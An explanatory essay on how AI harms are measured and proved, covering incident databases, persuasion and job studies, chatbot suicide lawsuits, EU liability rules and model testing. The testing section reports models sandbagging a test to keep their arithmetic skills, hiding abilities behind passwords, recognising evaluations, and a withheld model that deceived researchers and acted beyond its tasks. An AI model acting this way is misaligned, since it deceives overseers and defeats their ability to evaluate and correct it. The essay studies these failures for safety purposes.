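Aviation regulators keep lists of accidents, and two projects try to do something similar for AI. One, the AI Incident Database, accepts reports from the public and from experts. Its editors judge the reports by a growing set of rules instead of a fixed definition, because people disagree about what counts as AI and which harms it causes. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) counted 148 additions from May to July 2026, which brought the numbering to 1,618.

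The OECD's automated *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* draws on a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. An event is an incident if AI contributed to actual harm and a hazard if it plausibly could. The monitor listed about 14,557 incidents and hazards in late April 2026 and about 18,935 by 10 November, an increase of roughly 22 a day. The AI Incident Database was adding fewer than two a day.

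The OECD's larger total includes some odd entries, each of which counts as much as a fatal crash would. The monitor listed ten events for 10 November, four of them hazards. One hazard was a forecast that AI would eliminate 800,000 German jobs over 15 years, and another was Microsoft's lobbying against a proposed American ban on Chinese data-centre parts. The other six were incidents, including the airline Qantas's plan to cut 850 office jobs in Australia while outsourcing roles to India. An entry from the day before concerned a law professor whose AI assistant deleted his lecture notes, which he later recovered.

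Both lists are growing, but that doesn't show that AI is becoming more dangerous. The number of reported cases depends on three things:

reported cases = uses of AI × harms per use × share of harms reported.

The AI Incident Database recorded fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford's AI Index as cited by Globaia. People may be using AI more, each use may be more dangerous, or the press may be noticing a larger share of the harm. Any of these could explain the increase, and the counts alone can't show which happened. Public use of chatbots also grew rapidly in those years.

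The OECD partly corrects for press interest by measuring incidents as a share of all news about AI, and finds that this share has fallen. The share is a poor measure of danger, because it would also fall if newspapers wrote more about AI companies' stock prices.

Aviation has a much better denominator, passenger miles. Deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, according to the AI Incident Database. The equivalent for AI would be the number of conversations, or the hours that AI agents spend working, for each kind of use. Companies have much of this data. Regulators would also need to know how much harm goes unreported. They could perhaps estimate this by asking a random sample of people whether an AI scam had cost them money, as crime surveys do for burglary. They should also look at the total harm, not only the rate, because the total would double if each use became half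 as dangerous while use quadrupled.

Even a complete list of incidents would miss some diffuse harms. If chatbots shifted a country's opinion by one percentage point, there would be no incident to report, just as doctors could not tell which cancers came from fallout.

### Three obstacles

The first obstacle is that detecting a small effect takes a huge number of people. Suppose that half of a population would answer yes to some question, and researchers want to know whether a chatbot changes this by one point. They randomly assign people to two groups of *n* each, and only one group uses the chatbot. The variance of a yes-or-no answer near 50% is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, so chance alone makes the difference between the groups vary with a standard error of √(2 × 0.25 / *n*). Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. For that, the real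 effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors. Solving for *n* gives

*n* ≈ 16 × 0.25 / (shift)².

For a shift of 0.01, this comes to 40,000 people per group.

| Shift in opinion | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 400 |
| 5 points | 1,600 |
| 1 point | 40,000 |
| 0.1 points | 4,000,000 |

In a country with 50 million voters, a shift of 0.1 percentage points would still be 50,000 people. Researchers need fewer participants if they also ask everyone the question beforehand. If the first answers have a correlation of 0.8 with the later ones, detecting a one-point shift takes about 14,400 people per group. At £10 per person, a trial with two groups would cost nearly £300,000, which is a lot for a university department but very little for a large AI company.

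The second obstacle is finding a comparison group that AI hasn't affected. The judges in the leaded-petrol case had the same difficulty, since everyone breathed lead. People who never open a chatbot still read text that chatbots wrote and compete for jobs with chatbot users. Non-users also tend to differ from users in other ways, such as age. A trial that withholds one product from a random group of people would still leave them living in a society that uses AI.

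The third reason is that the technology changes before a study ends. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, cite an estimate that the length of tasks AI models can complete in half of attempts has doubled about every three months since 2024. At that rate, models at the end of a two-year study could handle tasks 256 times as long as at the start. Old studies of benzene were still useful in 1987 because the chemical was the same as in 1978, but a careful finding that a chatbot is harmless may apply only to a version that is no longer in use.

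### Persuasion

Researchers have made the most progress with persuasion, because they can randomly assign people to talk to an AI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In most of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

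The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the policies and had about eight hours of paid preparation. They moved people 8.3 points compared with the control group, and the AI moved them 4.6 points further. In the last experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI raised it by 21.

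The AI's advantage seems to have come mostly from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost immediately, whereas the debaters' averaged 54 words and took a minute and a half. An AI limited to human length and speed only tied with debaters who had practised against the original AI. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims, and participants were bad at telling which claims were false.

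When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, most of the effect on attitudes was gone. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The experiments therefore show that AI can persuade people who agree to a long conversation, but they are much weaker evidence of how it affects a country's opinions.

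Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion under conditions closer to ordinary use. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. For one randomly chosen group, it covertly argued against the person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group had an unmodified chatbot, and a third had the unmodified chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or one percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Since a chatbot can't make anyone sit through such a conversation, Velez and his colleagues think survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies.

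This is good evidence that eight weeks of covert persuasion doesn't have a large effect, and it shows that a trial can test for a diffuse harm and find very little. But the trial was too small to distinguish a one-point effect from none. If the three groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people, enough to reliably detect a shift of 0.12 standard deviations, or perhaps 0.07 after adjusting for people's initial views. Both are larger than the measured shift of 0.034. The control group also used a chatbot, so the trial measured the effect of covert arguments, not of chatbots in general.

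A one-point shift could decide a close election, but only if chatbots pushed most people in the same direction. In this trial the chatbot argued against each person's existing view, so in a divided country many of the shifts would cancel out.

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that AI's success at persuading people in studies hasn't carried over to the real world, because there is no evidence of it there. This lack of evidence counts strongly against very large effects, which campaigns would probably have noticed and exploited, but only weakly against effects of a point or less, which nobody would expect to see without an enormous trial.

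An AI's effect also depends on its goal. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Cheung (2026) had people decide on a donation after talking to an AI adviser, a human adviser or no one. Participants found the AI more convincing than the human, but gave about the same amount in all three cases. Hackenburg and colleagues had instructed their AI to raise money, which may explain much of the difference between the two studies' results.

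### Jobs

Nobody can randomly assign AI to half of a country's employers, so economists compare occupations. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used American payroll records and found no economy-wide job losses from AI. The records cover 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, according to GPA's *Researchers find no notable AI-related rise in unemployment*. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11% between ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and June 2026, while in less exposed occupations it rose by about 10%. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

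Nearly half of this gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, and AI may have caused some of that growth. Suppose each group of occupations employs 100 young people, and ten move from the more exposed group to the less exposed one. The groups then employ 90 and 110, a gap of 18%, although nobody is out of work. The move might still hurt those ten people if their new jobs pay less, but the 18% gap would greatly exaggerate the loss of employment.

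Frank and colleagues doubt that AI started the decline in job prospects in occupations exposed to it. Using unemployment insurance records, they found that the risk of unemployment in these occupations began rising in early 2022, months before ChatGPT. They also found, from millions of online career profiles, that people who graduated from 2021 onwards were entering exposed jobs at lower rates. American interest rates also started rising in 2022. When they left interest rates out of their analysis, exposure to AI seemed to have a large effect on unemployment after November 2022. When they let exposed occupations respond differently to interest rates, that effect was no longer significant.

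Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap they found remains after they control for exposure to interest rates, and that it grew from 15% to 19% over the past year, well after rates peaked. The decline also came mainly from less hiring of young people, which largely doesn't show up in unemployment claims. They concede that the gap shrinks when they account for education and is smaller in national surveys, and they don't present it as an estimate of AI's effect. AI probably explains some of the gap, especially the recent widening, but neither study can show how much.

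AI's effect seems easier to measure in call centres, since chatbots can do much of their work. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* puts worldwide employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Of 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the latest eight were lower than a year earlier. In middle-income countries, call centres kept pace with other office work until ChatGPT appeared, then fell behind. About half of the workers there who changed jobs went into other customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay.

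The Philippine industry's figures seem to contradict this. *AI remains helpful to contact centers* (Ayeng, 2026) reports a trade association's count of 1.68 million full-time employees, up about 4%. Both could be right, because the Philippine count includes other outsourced office work, and companies may be moving jobs from richer countries to the Philippines. *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) finds that the country's outsourcing revenue is still rising while job growth slows. AI making each worker more productive could explain this, but so could higher prices.

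In Jamaica, outsourcing employment fell by a third in two years, to about 40,000, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *20,000 outsourcing jobs lost, but AI not to blame, say experts* (2026). The head of the industry association blamed low productivity, a hurricane and a shortage of suitable workers. He may be right, but an outsourcing industry has a reason not to tell its customers that AI can replace it. Executives elsewhere may prefer to blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, which critics call "AI washing". Employers' explanations are therefore weak evidence of whether AI caused job losses.

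### Schools

Education is easier to study, because schools can give an AI tutor to some classes and not to others. But the result may depend heavily on the school. A tutor might raise maths scores by 0.3 standard deviations in one school and lower them by 0.3 in another.

If scores follow a bell curve, the first result would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 62nd percentile, and the second would move her to about the 38th. The average effect would be about zero, which would be wrong for both schools. Perhaps teachers led the sessions in the first school, while students in the second let the tutor do work they needed to practise. If students in a third school hardly used the tutor, a trial there would mostly measure the effect of offering it. A school deciding whether to buy an AI tutor would learn more from a trial in its own lessons than from an estimate of AI's effect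 on education as a whole.

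## Why a single injury is hard to trace to an AI system

A court hearing an injury claim has to decide what caused one person's injury. It can ignore AI's average effect on the population, but the cause of a single injury can be even harder to establish than that average, because nobody can run an experiment on someone who has already been hurt.

Lawyers first ask whether the injury would have happened without the product, a test called *but-for causation*. Suppose a man asks a pharmacy's chatbot whether he can stop taking his blood thinner. It tells him he can, he stops, and he has a stroke. If people like him have a 6% chance of a stroke each year without the drug and 2% with it, there is a two in three chance that the drug would have prevented his. But he had complained about bruises for months, so perhaps there was a 30% chance that he would have stopped anyway. The chance that the chatbot's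 answer made the difference is then 0.67 × 0.7, or 47%, which is less than even although each step alone is more likely than not.

The but-for test also counts too many things as causes, since the man would have been fine if his phone had run out of battery. Courts therefore also require *foreseeability*, meaning that a reasonable company would have anticipated this kind of harm. This requirement would easily rule out the phone's maker, but it might not rule out several other parties.

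| Party | What it did | Who has the evidence | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trained a model that is overconfident about medicine | Developer | Others changed the model |
| Company that adapted the model | Trained it on old customer chats, so it recommends doctors less often | That company | The original model was faulty |
| Deployer (the pharmacy) | Removed a warning from the chat window | Pharmacy | It trusted its suppliers |
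| User | Ignored the leaflet in the box | Nobody, perhaps | The chatbot told him to |

All four could be but-for causes at once. A court can divide the blame, but the man first has to work out whom to sue, and most of the evidence is on other people's servers.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using Character.AI, an app with chatbots that play characters, in April 2023. He talked mostly to ones based on *Game of Thrones*, and wrote in a journal that he felt he had fallen in love with one of them. He became withdrawn, did worse at school and quit the basketball team. In February 2024 he died by suicide, moments after exchanging messages with that chatbot.

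His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, its two founders, and Google. She argued that the company had designed its characters to seem human, which made Sewell dependent on them, and that it had failed to check users' ages or warn parents. She said she would have kept him off the app if she had known the dangers. The defendants' main arguments at this stage were about the law, not what caused his death. They said the chatbot's words were constitutionally protected speech, that the app was a service and not a product, and that they had no duty to prevent a suicide. Google added that it had neither made nor distributed the app.

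In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* go ahead. She wasn't prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims arose from its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not where they arose from ideas expressed in the conversations.

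The question of duty was harder, because Florida courts don't usually hold a defendant responsible for someone's suicide unless the defendant had custody of that person, as a hospital might. Nobody claimed that Character Technologies had custody of Sewell. Conway instead applied the more general rule that anyone who creates a foreseeable risk and can control it must take precautions. She also held that Google could be liable as the maker of a component, since Garcia alleged that the underlying model began at Google and that the app couldn't have run without Google's computing.

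None of this settled what caused Sewell's death, because a judge deciding whether to dismiss a case takes the plaintiff's allegations as true. According to the order, Sewell's therapist, who didn't know about the app, had blamed social media for his troubles. At a trial, the defence could have used this to dispute that the app caused his death.

The law professor Eric Goldman was sceptical of the ruling and warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like this one might give plaintiffs false hope. In January 2026 Garcia and the companies told the court they had agreed to settle, without disclosing the terms, so a jury will probably never decide the question of cause.

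### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide the following April. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They alleged that ChatGPT had helped him plan his death and offered to help write a note, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

OpenAI replied in November that Adam's full chat history shows that his death "was not caused by ChatGPT". According to Bloomberg Law (2025), the company said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. TechSpot reported that OpenAI also blamed his "misuse" of the product, because its terms forbid asking for advice about self-harm. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, answered that Adam had used ChatGPT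 "in the very way it was programmed to act".

The misuse argument is weak on foreseeability, since a company that forbids a use has evidently thought of it. Adam's earlier troubles are a better argument, though not a decisive one, because they make it more plausible that he would have died anyway. Courts generally hold that a victim's unusual vulnerability doesn't excuse the defendant, so conduct that would not have harmed a less vulnerable person can still be a cause. OpenAI also knew that some of its hundreds of millions of users were vulnerable.

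OpenAI may not have that defence in a newer case. In October 2026 Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that had also worked on the first Character.AI suits, announced a case over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old. It says that he had no history of mental health problems and that police found no family or emotional cause. If this is right, OpenAI has one fewer alternative explanation for his death, though parents and police don't always know what is troubling a teenager.

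### What chat logs can show

Chat logs are unusually good evidence. Investigators of a *Listeria* outbreak depend on what patients remember eating, whereas a chat log records every word with a timestamp. It can show who raised a subject first, whether the chatbot recommended getting help, and whether it later undid that advice.

Both sides in the Raine case rely on the same chat log. A harmful answer is still harmful if the model also recommended seeking help a hundred times, but its presence in the log doesn't prove that it changed what Adam did. Engineers could feed the conversation, up to a given message, into a safer version of the model and compare its answer with the original. But they couldn't find out how Adam would have responded to the new answer, because everything he wrote afterwards was a response to the original one.

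Someone who is already desperate may talk to a chatbot for longer, so long conversations could be a symptom of their distress, a cause of it, or both.

When someone dies by suicide soon after using a chatbot, the timing alone does not prove that the chatbot contributed. According to the World Health Organization, about 9 in every 100,000 people die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 45,000 of 500 million chatbot users would die by suicide each year even if chatbots had no effect, and some of them would have been talking to one shortly before. What the chatbot told them is therefore much more important than the fact that they used it.

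Plaintiffs can usually get the logs, but they may need a judge's help. In a case brought by a woman who says her ex-boyfriend used ChatGPT while stalking her, a San Francisco judge gave OpenAI a deadline to give her lawyers his logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*.

### The lawsuits in late 2026, and a bankruptcy

California has grouped the Raine case with similar ones under the name *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reports that there were about two dozen suits in July 2026 and that plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50. Swift thought the litigation could last for years.

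Winning one of these cases won't necessarily decide the others. The Daily Journal reported that a federal judge refused to pause a separate suit over a murder-suicide, partly because what OpenAI knew about the risk of self-harm may differ from what it knew about the risk of harm to others.

The lawsuits have had some effect even without a ruling on what caused the harm. Claims Journal reported that after the Raines sued, OpenAI announced parental controls and alerts for parents whose child might be in distress. A company may make such changes to protect its reputation before a jury reaches a verdict.

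Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It blamed high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). As of August, it was losing $8–9 million a month. It had more than $50 million of debt and an opening bid of $20 million from Disney, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*.

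Families with claims against an AI company can lose out if it goes bankrupt. An American bankruptcy normally freezes lawsuits against the company, and a buyer normally gets the business free of its old debts. Injured people and other creditors share what remains after the bankruptcy's costs and any lenders with collateral have been paid. For example, if a sale left $30 million for creditors owed $50 million, each would get 60 cents on the dollar. If successful lawsuits added $100 million of debt, each would get 20 cents. Insurance may cover some claims, but a family whose settlement the company hasn't yet paid may be treated like any other creditor.

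The freeze doesn't usually protect other defendants. Conway's ruling that Google could be liable as a component maker may therefore be worth more to families than her ruling on Character Technologies, because Google can pay.

Shavell's warning about companies that can't pay for the harm they do applies as much to a start-up with 20 million monthly users as to a small dairy. State attorneys general have instead tried to protect future users. They told the court that any sale had to address child safety and privacy, and reserved the right to object, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

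### When a false record counts as an injury

Many effects of software on people are less clearly injuries than a death is. The leading American case, *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), concerned a credit bureau that put alerts in people's files if their first and last names matched those of someone on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. Sergio Ramirez learned of his alert when a car dealer refused to sell to him. He sued on behalf of 8,185 people with such alerts.

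The US Supreme Court ruled by five to four that only 1,853 of the 8,185 class members could claim damages for the false alerts, because TransUnion had not sent the other 6,332 people's reports to other businesses. The majority held that those 6,332 had suffered no "concrete harm", and compared their alerts to an insulting letter that its writer leaves in a drawer. It said a risk of future harm could justify a court order to stop the conduct, but could not by itself justify damages. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, asked why it was so speculative that a company that sells credit reports would sell one.

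The drawer comparison does not fit AI well. Suppose hiring software wrongly marks 8,000 applicants as dishonest and puts them at the bottom of the list, and employers open only 500 of their files. The other 7,500 people may have lost a chance at a job because nobody read their files. That should count as a real loss, but few of them would ever find out about it.

The ruling limits who can sue in federal court, but it doesn't stop a regulator from fining a company for all 8,185 alerts, so a regulator may still be able to enforce a rule when the harm is too uncertain for a lawsuit.

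### Crimes in which AI played some part

When AI helps with a crime, the attacker usually can't be found. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers who it believed worked for the Chinese government had used its Claude model against about thirty organisations and broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80–90% of the work.

A victim of such an attack sees that someone got in, but not who it was or what tools they used. Anthropic could see the AI's part because the hackers had used its servers. If they had downloaded a model and run it on their own machines, there might have been no log to find. Similarly, someone defrauded over the phone may never learn whether the voice was a clone, unless the call was recorded.

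Even Anthropic's figure doesn't show how much difference the AI made, because an AI can do nearly all the work in an attack that would have happened without it. Government hackers are skilled and might have broken into the same organisations anyway, only more slowly. Or perhaps AI let them attack thirty targets when they would otherwise have managed ten. In that case, AI was a but-for cause of twenty of the attacks, but no victim could tell whether it was one of the twenty.

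The law adds another difficulty, because a defendant often isn't liable for harm caused by somebody else's deliberate crime unless it should have foreseen that crime. AI developers do foresee hacking, and several publish tests of how well their models can do it. In the Garcia case, Conway held that Google's alleged internal research on the dangers of its own models supported an inference that it knew the app was defective. This gives companies a bad incentive to avoid studying how their products might hurt people, because the findings give plaintiffs evidence against them.

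### Easing the burden of proof in Europe

The European Union has tried two ways of helping people who can't prove what happened inside somebody else's software. One was the AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 for cases in which a company was at fault. If a claimant proved the fault and showed that it had probably influenced the AI's output, courts could have presumed that the fault caused the output. The claimant would still have had to show that the output caused the damage. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

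The new Product Liability Directive remains in place. It covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. Claimants must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but they don't have to show that the company was careless. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes a defect. If the product is defective and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court presumes causation. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect, the causal link or both, as long as the claimant shows that they are likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

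How much this rule helps depends on the country. A German judge normally has to be convinced of a fact, so a claim becomes much easier to prove if the judge can accept that the fact is likely. American juries already decide such cases on what is more likely than not, so the rule would change less there. In the blood-thinner example, a German court might reason that strokes are a typical result of wrongly stopping the drug, presume causation, and leave the companies to show that the man would have stopped anyway.

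The directive lets individuals claim compensation for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost private data, but not for a lost job or money sent to a fraudster. A hacked company can't claim under it. Under the directive, information is not a product, so European courts may have to separate a chatbot's design from its words, much as Conway did.

Industry groups object that presumptions make companies pay for harm they may not have caused. They also fear that disclosure will expose trade secrets and that insurance costs will fall hardest on small developers. Supporters reply that a claimant must show that the claim is likely before the last presumption applies, and that judges can keep secrets confidential. Also, only the company has the logs and test results and can rerun the model.

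That reply is convincing about defects, which the company does know more about, but less convincing about causation. In a case like Adam Raine's, neither the family nor OpenAI has evidence of what the boy would have done if he had received different answers. A presumption would then decide who bears the loss when neither side can prove its case, as Congress's presumption did for people downwind of the Nevada tests. A reasonable argument for choosing the company is that it can spread the cost over its customers. But the directive doesn't require AI companies to carry insurance, so a European family that won against a bankrupt developer could still go unpaid.

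## Testing models instead of waiting for harm

Lawsuits and population studies can start only once AI may have hurt someone. Testing, the middle step of the build-test-regulate sequence, could provide evidence earlier. It did for nuclear weapons, since seismologists could use a test to estimate the power of a new bomb that no one had used in war.

A nuclear test has physical effects that other countries can detect without permission, and being observed doesn't make a bomb perform worse.

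In a capability evaluation, testers give a model tasks, such as finding security holes in software, and score its answers. The developer usually runs the evaluation on its own computers, where no outsider can detect it. The score depends on how well the testers draw out the model's abilities, and a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

### What a test can miss

Testers can draw out more of a model's ability by writing better instructions, giving it tools, or letting it try many times. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 2% of attempts. Testers who try once will almost certainly see it fail, while testers who try 100 times have an 87% chance of seeing at least one success. Even 100 failures in a row would be compatible with a true success rate of 3%. Tests can therefore show that a model has an ability much more convincingly than they can show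 that it lacks one.

A model may also underperform deliberately. In 2024 the evaluation group Apollo Research gave several models a multiplication test, along with documents about the consequences of their scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 99% of the answers right when the documents gave it a reason to do well. It got 34% right when the documents indicated that the developers would remove its arithmetic skills if it scored above 50%.

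Further training is a partial remedy. Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, and found that a little further training on good answers usually brought the ability back. But this works only for tests of ability. Alignment tests measure tendencies, such as whether a model deceives its users, and further training would change the tendency that the testers want to measure.

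Suppose that one model in ten has a dangerous tendency, and that an alignment test catches 80% of those models and passes 95% of the harmless ones. A pass then lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to 2.3%. If half the dangerous models recognise the test and behave well, the test catches only 40% of the dangerous models, and a pass lowers the chance to 6.6%. Nobody knows the real figures. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Cotra (2026) adds in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training has only taught models to do well on the published alignment tests.

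Testing can also do damage, as the Castle Bravo nuclear test did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which a mistake in the setup of security tests let models gain access to other organisations' real systems.

### If-then commitments

Companies connect tests to action through if-then commitments. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months.

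A company first chooses an ability that would make a model dangerous, such as giving a novice substantial help with a biological weapon. It then sets a capability threshold, a test result that triggers safeguards or a halt, and decides which safeguards a model at that level would need. The company tests each new model, and if one reaches the threshold, the safeguards have to be in place before the company releases it. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's original policy also required the company to pause development if the safeguards weren't ready.

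The threshold has to be well below the dangerous level. If an ability doubles every three months and the safeguards take six months to build, the company needs a warning when a model has a quarter of the dangerous ability. If its testers also draw out only half of what a model can do, the warning has to come when the measured ability is an eighth of the dangerous level. With a threshold that low, the company will sometimes build safeguards for a model that didn't need them.

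### Safeguards for a model that might not need them

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a stricter set of protections, called AI Safety Level 3, although it had not established that the model was dangerous. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* says the company had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 required them. It could rule out the need for these protections for its previous model, but not for Opus 4.

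The policy required the protections unless Anthropic had shown that the model was far enough below the threshold. American drug law also puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer, but here Anthropic was both the manufacturer and the regulator.

The protections were fairly narrow. Separate programs called classifiers monitored what users typed and what the model answered. They blocked extended help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but weren't meant to stop people from looking up single facts that are easy to find elsewhere. Anthropic also added more than 100 security controls against theft of the model's weights, including limits on how fast data could leave its systems. At a thousandth of the speed of a gigabit connection, copying a terabyte of weights would take three months, which gives the company time to notice.

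This was a good case for acting early. The safeguards required a moderate amount of extra computing and blocked some innocent questions, but Anthropic could have removed them if later tests had been reassuring. They didn't work perfectly. In August 2026 the company disclosed a previously overlooked eleven-month gap in its classifiers, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's report of that name.

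### Can AI help novices in a laboratory?

Some of the concern about Opus 4 came from a small trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used the model scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those with only the internet. But someone who writes a better plan may still be unable to carry it out.

Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues tested this more directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). From June to August 2025, 153 novices attempted a series of biology tasks in a real laboratory. A randomly chosen 77 had access to AI models, while the other 76 had only the internet. The comparison group is needed to isolate the marginal risk, the risk a technology adds beyond what people could already do without it.

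Four of the 77 people with AI completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times.

The result is reassuring about large effects, but the trial could have missed a moderate one. So few people finished the sequence that the trial could have reliably detected only a more than threefold increase in the completion rate. It also provides little evidence about people with some training, who might get further with the same help, or about models released since.

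Anthropic (2026), explaining a new version of its policy, says its models pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue from those tests that the risk is low. But the tests don't show that the risk is high either, since answering questions isn't the same as doing laboratory work. The company supported a long laboratory trial and found the results ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time it ended.

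More recent trials may be more worrying. In an October 2026 reply reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had strong biological safeguards because it had seen "concerning results in bio uplift trials". A government would need to know the number of participants, the comparison group and the size of the effect before it could base a rule on those results.

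### The model OpenAI kept back

OpenAI had planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but confirmed in late September that it wouldn't, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to Reuters, OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a *Wall Street Journal* account in which the model tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks.

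No customer had used the model, so OpenAI gave up a product based on test results alone. Those results are more credible than passing results would have been. A model could have passed by recognising the tests and hiding its bad behaviour, and a company has little reason to invent a failure that delays its own product.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A pass by a successor is harder to interpret than the earlier failure. If developers correct whatever a test catches and then rerun it, the score will improve even if bad behaviour the test never measured remains. Testers can reduce this problem by holding back some tests until the end of training. But OpenAI alone sets its standard for passing, and outsiders can't easily tell whether that standard has changed.

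### How much outside reviewers can check

One answer is to have someone other than the developer test the models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has done more of this than almost anyone, but it still depends heavily on the developers. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, it relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR also ran a few tests itself during ten working days of access. Anthropic then had a chance to edit METR's summary.

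In August 2026 Anthropic reported that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning models pursuing aims their developers didn't intend, was low. It had previously described the risk as "very low". In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

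It is uncomfortable to call a risk low because a model lacks the capability to cause harm, since that reason gets weaker with each more capable model. If the safety case rested on alignment or good monitoring instead, it might still hold for the next release.

Anthropic could have vetoed the review but didn't, and it removed nothing. It was less open about how far AI is speeding up its own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a serious reason, since publishing the details might increase the danger METR was assessing. But the redactions also mean that readers have to take METR's word for much of its conclusion.

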